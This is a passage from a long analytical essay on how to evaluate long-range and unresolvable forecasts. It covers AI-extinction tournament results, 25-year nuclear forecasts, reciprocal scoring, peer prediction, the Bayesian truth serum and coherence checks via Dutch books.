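Narayanan and Kapoor trust none of the numbers, but write that anyone who does should prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates, because past research found domain experts to be worse forecasters. The near-tie weakens this common argument, because the experts in this tournament did not forecast worse than the superforecasters.

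Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule. Neither rule is much use for forecasting extinction, because there is no past trend to extend and the no-change rule always gives extinction a probability of zero.

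To test the original hope, the institute correlated participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant for every risk it examined. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

### What 38 questions can rule out

A score based on 38 questions measures skill with a lot of noise, and noise in one of two quantities shrinks the correlation between them. If a share R of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill and the rest reflects luck on these particular questions,

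observed correlation = true correlation × √R.

If R is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.15. With 169 participants, the 95% margin of error around zero is also about 0.15, so the tournament could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3, though it would probably have detected a much stronger one.

More participants would not solve the problem, because everyone faced the same 38 outcomes. People who expected rapid technological change did better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. With more AI questions and fewer climate questions,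 people who expected rapid change would have looked more skilful. If they also worry more about AI, the correlation would have changed too, even with the same forecasts.

The result is therefore poor evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. These records also give no reason to favour either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. A second set of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

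### Forecasts of AI progress

The two groups differed in their accuracy on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
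| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' forecasts would fit the results about 65 times better than the superforecasters'. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than expected. If we count them as a single surprise, the experts' forecasts fit only about three times better, which is a modest reason to prefer their view of AI progress.

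Later forecasts show a similar pattern. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

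Todd also counts his own errors. In August 2025 he joined a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who are being surveyed over three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026.

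Todd mostly compares single best guesses with results, so his article can't show whether anyone's probabilities were calibrated. His evidence also comes from one period of fast progress, in which anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate. Company leaders have commercial reasons to predict it, and their success is weak evidence that they would have noticed a slowdown.

Forecasts a year ahead were better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was 13 points too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test. But most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, as Todd notes. In an older set of Metaculus forecasts, people underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the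 growth of computing power and research publications, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

### From benchmark errors to extinction estimates

If superforecasters were too slow on AI benchmarks, it is tempting to conclude that they are too low on AI extinction as well. To see how far this follows, we can write a forecaster's estimate as a product:

P(extinction from AI by 2100) = P(AI becomes powerful enough by 2100) × P(extinction if it does).

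Olympiad medals and FrontierMath scores are mainly evidence about the first factor. Suppose a superforecaster with an estimate of 0.38% had given powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. If recent progress made her certain it would arrive, her estimate would only double, to 0.76%. To reach the experts' 3% through the first factor alone, she would need to have started with a probability below 13%. Otherwise, most of the disagreement concerns the second factor, and benchmark results provide little direct evidence about it.

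Near-term results on AI progress could indirectly affect estimates of the probability of extinction given powerful AI. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2070, people have less time to develop safeguards, so extinction may become more likely. A superforecaster might also conclude that the experts understand AI better than she does and move all her AI estimates towards theirs. But the climate questions give her a reason for caution. Experts predicted faster change than superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their success on AI may therefore come from a general expectation of rapid change and not from a better understanding of AI.

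If a forecaster's predictions of AI benchmark results were far off, it seems reasonable for her to revise her dates for future AI milestones a lot and her extinction estimate less. How much less depends on her reasons for the estimate, which an accuracy score doesn't show.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The tournament's resolved questions cover three years at most. Longer records with usable probabilities are rare, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. The best exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over five, ten and 25 years.

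Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test. The 1997 participants also forecast border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. The "base rate" column in the table shows the Brier score from using the observed base rate as the probability for every case.

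| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

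Accuracy fell with time, but some skill remained after 25 years. In 25-year forecasts, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that later declared nuclear weapons and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports an AUC of 0.97 for the specialists and 0.89 for the non-specialists on these forecasts. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

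The nuclear result rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues report a highly significant advantage for specialists, but their test treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, even though Pakistan's 1998 tests appear in five of them. Only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The study shows that useful 25-year forecasts are possible on a favourable subject, but not how common such subjects are.

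Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to 100 years. On the fitted curves, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% shortly after the 50-year mark, while nuclear forecasts stay better than that for the whole century. But always saying 50% is a very weak standard for rare events. Predicting that no country would change its nuclear status would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, less than half the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

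One question from 1997 tests more directly whether near-term accuracy can guide long-range forecasts. Participants gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The nuclear specialists had been more accurate about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, so we might want to adopt their probabilities for nuclear use too.

| Use of a nuclear weapon within | Nuclear specialists | Others |
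|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

For the periods that have ended, the specialists gave lower probabilities of a nuclear attack and scored better, since none occurred. For the periods still running, the two groups gave almost the same answer, so knowing who is more skilful doesn't help. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that the specialists' lead is fragile. If a nuclear attack had happened between 1997 and 2007, which most specialists considered unlikely, their average Brier score on this question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

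### Long-run results of randomised trials

Waiting 25 years for each outcome is impractical. Researcher David Rhys Bernard's Manifund funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, describes a way to shorten the wait. He used seven randomised trials that had published early results, typically from two years after the start, and were about to produce results from years five to ten. Forecasters saw only the early results, so predicting the effect in year ten was close to making an eight-year forecast, but Bernard could score it within months.

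*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), a preprint, covers 25,980 forecasts by 511 people of the effects of interventions. Such forecasts are closer to policy questions than forecasts of the state of the world are. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people. Experienced forecasters also did better than academics on a logarithmic score, which takes account of the whole range of effects a person considers possible, but their central estimates were no more accurate. They were better at judging how uncertain to be, although all three groups were overconfident.

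Neither academics nor experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks, just as individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat the trend. Advice on forecasting and extra details about the trial didn't help either. Organisers may get better long-range forecasts by combining many people's answers and comparing them with a simple rule than by searching for the most skilful individual.

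### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough. An astronomer can calculate the risk from large asteroids, because physics and thousands of smaller impacts show how size relates to frequency, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves a forecaster's personal judgement, which only her track record can support.

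Some critics argue that a track record on near-term questions can't show that a person's long-range forecasts are reliable. Someone who has called many elections correctly would not convince us that aliens will land next year, because the two subjects have too little in common. Long-range estimates also vary too much to inspire confidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

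Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of rare risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

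This conclusion is too strong. The calculation gives F and G different events, so most of the noise comes from which of them got the harder questions. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only on those with a true probability below 1%, and luck on the others cancels out. About 100,000 shared events are then enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of these affect the comparison. Extreme exaggeration is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the chance of that was only 5% by her own estimates.

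Someone with several hundred resolved questions about similar rare events could therefore detect exaggeration by a forecaster like G. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds for AI extinction because there are no comparable events to supply such questions, not because scoring rules can't detect exaggeration.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but it is an argument about motives, and the tournament's results on AI progress point to an error in the other direction. They see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, where a good record is evidence of future accuracy. For extinction, they want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to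 reject restrictions on AI development.

One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy should also help if the risk is high. Tetlock and colleagues make the related point that giving no weight to long-range forecasters with good records implies certainty that the past is no guide to the period in question, and that this certainty also needs a justification.

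Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, who must justify their numbers first. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a principle about government, and no forecasting record could confirm or refute it. In the nuclear industry, the burden falls on the operator, who must show in a safety case that a reactor is safe before running it. Someone who thinks AI developers should have the same duty can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about unreliable probabilities and still favour restrictions.

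## Scoring experts against other people's judgements

An organiser can immediately score a forecast about 2100 by measuring how close it is to other people's forecasts. This also works for counterfactual questions, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. If the other people are good judges, closeness to their answers is some evidence of accuracy. Rewarding closeness also gives experts a reason to work hard on a question that will never resolve.

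### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose four steps:

1. Recruit forecasters with a record of accuracy.
2. Divide them into two groups that cannot communicate.
3. Ask each forecaster to predict the median of the other group's forecasts.
4. Pay her more the closer she comes, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

A forecaster who thinks the other group is careful and honest will expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best guess at the median will also be her best guess at the answer.

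When experts are scored against each other's judgements, an expert's best answer depends on what she expects the others to say. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without any thought, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same number, and nothing otherwise. If Anna expects Bob and Charlie to give the same number, she should give it too, even if it is 0, because any other answer loses the prize. Agreement on any of the three numbers is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. Agreeing on 0 wins the same prize as agreeing on 500 million and takes less work.

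Karger and colleagues add assumptions to remove the lazy equilibrium. They assume that Anna always does the serious modelling, that Bob and Charlie know at least one forecaster does so, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume everyone believes that careful work will lead the others to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working out what Anna will say, which means doing the modelling themselves.

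One careful forecaster is enough in this example only because the prize requires unanimity. In the version they recommend for real use, the score depends on a median, so one is not enough. If eleven members of a twelve-person team answer 0, the team's median is 0 whatever the twelfth member answers, and everyone on the other team should also answer 0. To rule out this pattern of answers, forecasters must expect more than half of the other team to be careful.

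The belief that careful people will agree is also doubtful for the hardest questions, since participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk kept disagreeing about AI.

In practice, the method depends on recruiting people who care about being right. Karger and colleagues also suggest requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions and awarding prizes for written reasons that outside judges find convincing.

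### Private information and collusion

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage an expert from using what only she knows. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best forecast is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

If everyone has independent and unbiased information, the two estimates are the same and she reports what she believes. But suppose she has read an article in a language that few forecasters know, and it convinces her that a risk is 30%. If she expects the others to say 10% and gives the two goals equal weight, she should report 20%.

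The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each has only a 1% chance, that figure rises to 61%. Anyone who does find it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. This is a serious drawback for expert panels, because organisers often recruit specialists for knowledge that few others have.

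Forecasters can also cheat, for example if two friends on opposite teams agree on their numbers and skip the analysis. Karger and colleagues recommend hiding who belongs to which team, monitoring the discussions and comparing each forecast with those of several teams.

### A randomised test with a proven panel

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would resolve within a month. After exclusions, they had 1,284 participants from an online survey platform. Each participant forecast five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, for each of ten quantities for 30 June, including new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney.

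The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes would win $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a random draw would decide the winners. The table gives each group's median standardised error, on a scale where lower is better and the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

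| | Brier | Reciprocal | Control | Superforecaster panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 423 | 428 | 433 | 17 |
| Error of the central forecast | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 | −0.87 |
| Error of all five percentiles | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 | −0.82 |
| Median minutes spent | 41 | 44 | 37 | 135 |

On the main measure, the error of the central forecast, reciprocal scoring did clearly better than no incentive (p = 0.001) and about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40). The two scoring methods could still differ, since with standard errors of about 0.05 in each group, the data cannot rule out a true gap of 0.1, more than half the improvement that either incentive produced.

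Brier scoring did better on the second measure (p = 0.03), but that measure favours narrow ranges, whether or not they are justified. It adds up the squared distances between all five percentiles and the outcome, so a participant would get the best expected score by stating the same central number five times. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain its lead. Neither measure tests calibration, so the study does not show whether reciprocal scoring leads people to give ranges of the right width.

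The most important limitation is the choice of reference panel. Its members were proven superforecasters, much more accurate than the participants, and could win money for being close to the real outcomes. Participants in the reciprocal group were therefore predicting the forecasts of people who were themselves trying to predict those outcomes. On a question that never resolves, no one can score the panel against an outcome either.

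Lehmann considers this design closer to proxy scoring, in which the organiser scores each forecast against a combined forecast that is probably more accurate than any individual's. He also points out that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding than people recruited online. The experiment is good evidence that people will make an effort when scored against a panel they respect, but it did not test two groups of equals predicting each other's judgements.

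### Forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues scored two comparable groups against each other's estimates. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then estimated how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close her estimates were to the other team's medians.

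The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of lives saved in 2020. They estimated that a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000, and that a $20 billion prize for a vaccine would save the fewest.

Nobody can verify these estimates, because the policies never took effect in the form described. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research on similar measures. Some of that research agreed, for example in finding that banning only large gatherings had little effect. But the forecasters chose the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. If so, the later studies cannot confirm the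 forecast either.

The agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than it appears. They did not communicate, but both could read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they could easily make the same mistakes. The only part of the exercise that resolved suggests that they did. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but there had been nearly 317,000 deaths before October. The error for 2020 was more than twice the largest effect the teams estimated for any policy. Some of that error would cancel when they compared two forecasts for the same year, but nobody knows how much.

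In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs. They put the average difference at about 15%.

### Peer prediction

In reciprocal scoring, experts predict other people's forecasts. In peer prediction, an expert reports her own observation or opinion, and the organiser calculates what it implies about her colleagues' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction method in 2005.

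Suppose half of all dams of a certain type have a hidden crack. An inspector notices warning signs at 60% of the cracked dams and 20% of the sound ones. The organiser and all the inspectors know these figures, but nobody can look inside a dam. An inspector who sees warning signs should put the chance of a crack at 75% and the chance that a colleague will see signs too at 50%. If she sees none, both probabilities are one in three.

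Each inspector reports "signs" or "no signs". The organiser picks a colleague at random and pays her a fixed sum plus

ln P(colleague's report | her report).

This is the logarithmic score for the prediction that her report implies, with higher scores being better. If her colleagues are honest, an inspector who saw signs expects −0.69 for reporting them and −0.75 for hiding them. An inspector who saw none expects −0.64 for saying so and −0.69 for inventing them. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, although nobody ever finds out which dams are cracked.

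But if all the inspectors report "no signs" at every dam, each scores ln(2/3), or −0.41, which is higher than they would score by reporting honestly. None can gain by breaking the agreement, and the organiser learns nothing from their reports.

Peer prediction also fails if colleagues' reports are unrelated to what an expert knows. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a proposed scheme for rewarding honest grades whose score was independent of the grader's information. Giving the same grade every time earned at least as much reward as grading honestly, and the project's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

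A later method called Correlated Agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer. As Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, explain, it rewards agreement on the same question and penalises agreement on different ones. For the dams, the payment is

S(her report on dam 1, colleague's report on dam 1) − S(her report on dam 2, colleague's report on dam 3),

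where S is 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they do not. Honest inspectors agree about the same dam 60% of the time and "agree" about different dams 52% of the time, so they earn 0.08 on average. Inspectors who always report "no signs" earn 1 − 1 = 0.

However, inspectors who all report the opposite of what they saw also earn 0.08. Lehmann notes that even mechanisms designed to resist collusion cannot distinguish true reports from reports that everyone has reversed, and that no mechanism of this kind is fully immune to collusion.

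### The Bayesian truth serum

The organiser in the dam example had to know how often inspectors see warning signs. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each expert two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the other experts will give each answer? An expert who gives answer k receives

ln(xₖ/yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ/xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the share of experts who gave answer j, yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and pⱼ is her prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

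The first term favours honesty because an expert's own opinion is evidence about what others think. An inspector who sees warning signs expects half of her colleagues to see them, while one who sees none expects a third of her colleagues to see them. Each therefore thinks the others underestimate how common her own answer will be. In a large honest panel, an inspector who saw signs expects a first term of 0.11 if she reports them and −0.19 if she says she saw none.

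The method has serious drawbacks for probability judgements. According to Lehmann, the original version needs a large panel and accepts only answers from a fixed list, so the organiser must sort probabilities into bands. It also assumes the experts would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Like peer prediction, it has equilibria in which experts answer dishonestly and score at least as well as in the honest equilibrium.

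Lehmann gives an example from a study of long-term energy prices. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25%, or by at least 51%, would have received high scores, while those who predicted a rise of 26–50% would have received negative scores. No single outcome could make the middle forecast less accurate than both of the others, so these scores cannot have reflected accuracy.

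The second question can still help an organiser combine answers. Suppose 70% of experts say a dam is safe and 30% say it is unsafe, but the experts predicted on average that only 20% would say unsafe. "Unsafe" is then more popular than expected, possibly because the minority knows something the majority does not. Prelec and colleagues found that choosing the surprisingly popular answer beat choosing the majority's. Lehmann reports mixed results in later studies and notes that the original comparison left out the best existing ways of combining forecasts.

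*Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) uses a market for a similar purpose. Participants say whether they endorse a statement and trade an asset whose value depends on the share who endorse it. The organiser then trusts whichever side made money, the buyers or the sellers. In the paper's theory and data, this worked better than following the majority.

### What happens when people use these methods

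Lehmann reports that when Gao and colleagues had online workers play a very simple peer-prediction game for many rounds, the players soon settled on dishonest answers that paid more. Players who received a fixed payment reported more truthfully. The comparison is biased towards fixed pay, because telling the truth took no effort in this game, whereas a good forecast usually requires research.

In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn the most but do not explain the method. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and it often works. In one study, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people who answered a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. A third group answered the hypothetical question after hearing that honest answers would earn the most, and said 47%. But this approach tests whether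 people believe the claim, which the organiser could make without using any particular formula. The claim may also be false, since honesty earns the most only if the other participants are honest and the method's assumptions hold.

Mandal and colleagues tried peer prediction on forecasts. In October 2018, 891 online workers answered 18 questions about sport, entertainment, politics and the economy, and could update their answers for seven days. The researchers assigned them to four groups. The first received a Brier-based payment once the outcomes were known, and the second received daily payments based on Correlated Agreement. The third received the Brier-based payment and a daily message about their rank under Correlated Agreement. The fourth received both types of payment.

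Daily payments made workers return more often and revise more, but the groups' average accuracy did not differ significantly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their mean scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726, all below the 0.75 that a worker would have scored by always answering 50%.

Mandal and colleagues suggest that combining Brier payments with daily rankings would give the best accuracy for longer-term forecasts, because it increased engagement without reducing accuracy. Lehmann rightly calls this conjecture dubious. The questions resolved within a week, and the extra activity had not made forecasts measurably better even over that period. But he goes too far in saying that the workers had no foresight. A simple average of their forecasts scored about 0.80 in every group, so they had some useful information but were individually too extreme. He also writes that the study compared workers with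 forecasters from an earlier tournament, but the paper describes pairing each worker with 100 other users and using the tournament data only to set the reward table and the average payment.

An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee is more encouraging. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one, and could do extra work to draw a marble from the true box. Lehmann reports that people paid according to other participants' answers did more of this work than people with no incentive, but less than people paid according to the right answer. The researchers explained the payments in full, so the experiment tested the method itself.

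Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 such mechanisms and concludes that organisers should not yet use them in science, policy or business. There is little evidence for them, and most are so complicated that participants cannot tell how their answers affect their pay. He compares them with simply asking people what they think, which is the usual practice when no outcome is available and often works well.

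Work published since the first version of the review has not changed these conclusions much. In the review's 2025 update, Lehmann adds a study by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events. Forecasts were more accurate with proxy scoring than without an incentive, and about as accurate as with the Brier score. This is the most relevant new result for rare risks, although the researchers could measure accuracy only because the events resolved.

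Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual proofs that honesty is optimal assume each extra point is worth the same to the expert. That assumption fails if only the top scorers win a prize, as in the Replication Markets surveys. Zhang and colleagues found no existing mechanism that naturally keeps honesty optimal for all such payment schemes without strong assumptions.

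The newest tests use language models instead of people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) rewards a model's answer according to how much it helps to predict other models' answers:

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that the method, which needs no answer key, is effective for both evaluating and training models. Lehmann's concern about complexity matters less for models, because training changes their behaviour whether or not anyone explains the reward to them. For the same reason, success with models is weak evidence about how human experts would respond.

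### Predicting a careful researcher's conclusions

An organiser can also score quick judgements against a slower and more careful one. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial of this with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, including one that Britain's laws favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on each and recorded a first estimate. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

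The organisers drew eight of the ten claims at random for her to investigate. As in the lottery for replications, the forecasters did not know in advance which claims would count.

The average prediction from a group of 19 people interested in forecasting had a logarithmic score of −0.5, roughly what someone gets for giving 70% to a claim that proves true. A second group, recruited from an online work platform, scored about −4, which is like giving 5% to such a claim. The second group had less time and did not know who would judge the claims, so the comparison is weak evidence of any difference in ability.

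Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates also scored about −4. She predicted poorly what she would think after proper research, and the forecasters did much better. A good researcher's first estimate may therefore be a bad substitute for her considered view.

The forecasts cost about 20% more than her own research would have, although the organisers were not trying to keep the cost down. She read a summary of the forecasters' sources and arguments, without their probabilities, before reaching her conclusions. This may have pulled her towards their view and improved their scores. The organisers checked her consistency by having her research two of the claims for another three hours and reread her notes on the rest a week later. Her answers changed little, but nobody compared them with an independent source of truth.

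A researcher's later judgement can correct hasty mistakes, because the researcher looks at evidence that the forecasters may not have seen. It cannot correct errors in the evidence itself or mistakes that the researcher and forecasters share. It also helps only where more research would change a careful person's mind.

### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose the evidence supports a probability q, but a reference panel's median is q + b because its members all make the same mistake. An expert who reports r receives a penalty of

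(r − q − b)².

An expert scored against a panel's median gets the best score by reporting q + b, where q is the probability the evidence supports and b is the panel's shared error. If the panel says 1% and the evidence supports 10%, the squared-error penalty is 0.0081 for an expert who says 10% and 0.0001 for one who says 2%. A larger panel reduces the effect of individual errors on the median but does not reduce the shared error.

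More elaborate formulas have the same weakness. Suppose that half of the dams are tall, and the inspectors all wrongly believe that tall dams are the cracked ones. They report "signs" at every tall dam and "no signs" everywhere else. Their reports match every time for the same dam and half of the time for different dams, so their average score under Correlated Agreement is 0.5. Honest inspectors who looked for real warning signs scored 0.08. The inspectors with the false theory score about six times as high because they can all apply it in exactly the same way.

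The truth serum can reveal a majority's mistake if a minority of experts notice it and the others underestimate the size of that minority. If no expert notices the mistake, an answer may still be more popular than the experts predicted, but not because some of them knew better.

Shared errors are common in forecasting. Both COVID-19 teams expected far too few deaths, and superforecasters, AI researchers and the public all underestimated recent AI progress. A score based on agreement would have penalised the few whose forecasts were more accurate.

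The choice of panel can also determine who looks accurate. In the existential risk tournament, an AI expert with a typical view of extinction from AI would have scored well against her colleagues' median and badly against the superforecasters'. An organiser who picks either group as the reference therefore favours that group's view.

In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement is only a "silver standard". They would trust it where it reduces noise or bias, or predicts real outcomes. They propose pairing every question that resolves slowly with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days and organisers can eventually compare the two scores.

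Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock tested a related combination on two past tournaments, scoring resolved forecasts against outcomes and unresolved ones against the crowd. Lehmann reports that this was better than using resolved questions alone at identifying the forecasters who would prove most accurate, especially early on, when few questions had resolved. But scores based on the crowd alone predicted final accuracy extremely well in one tournament and hardly at all in the other, and Lehmann found nothing in their paper to explain the difference. An organiser whose questions never resolve cannot tell which of the two tournaments her panel resembles.

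## Checks on consistency, response to evidence and measurable proxies

Comparing experts with one another cannot expose a mistake they all share. But an organiser can also check one expert's answers for consistency, see how they change when the evidence changes, and test her on similar quantities that have already been measured. An expert, or a computer program used in her place, can fail any of these tests before the outcome she was asked about is known.

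### A sure loss on one dam

Probabilities must obey a few rules whatever happens in the world:

- **Negation.** The probabilities of a claim and of its opposite add up to 100%.
- **Conjunction.** Two claims together cannot be more likely than either one alone. They also cannot be too unlikely: if one has a probability of 90% and the other 80%, the chance that both are true is at least 70%.
- **Conditioning.** The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B if A is true.

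Suppose an engineer gives a 50% chance of a major flood this decade, a 40% chance that the dam fails if the flood comes, and a 30% chance that the flood comes and the dam fails. The first two numbers imply 20% for the third. Someone who bets with her at her own prices can take ten cents from her in every case:

| Bet (her gain or loss in cents) | No flood | Flood, dam holds | Flood, dam fails |
|---|---|---|---|
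| She pays 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the flood comes and the dam fails | −30 | −30 | +70 |
| She sells for 40 cents a ticket worth $1 if the dam fails in the flood, and refunds the price if no flood comes | 0 | +40 | −60 |
| She sells for 20 cents a ticket worth 40 cents if the flood comes | +20 | −20 | −20 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists if and only if a set of probabilities is incoherent, meaning that it breaks at least one of the rules.

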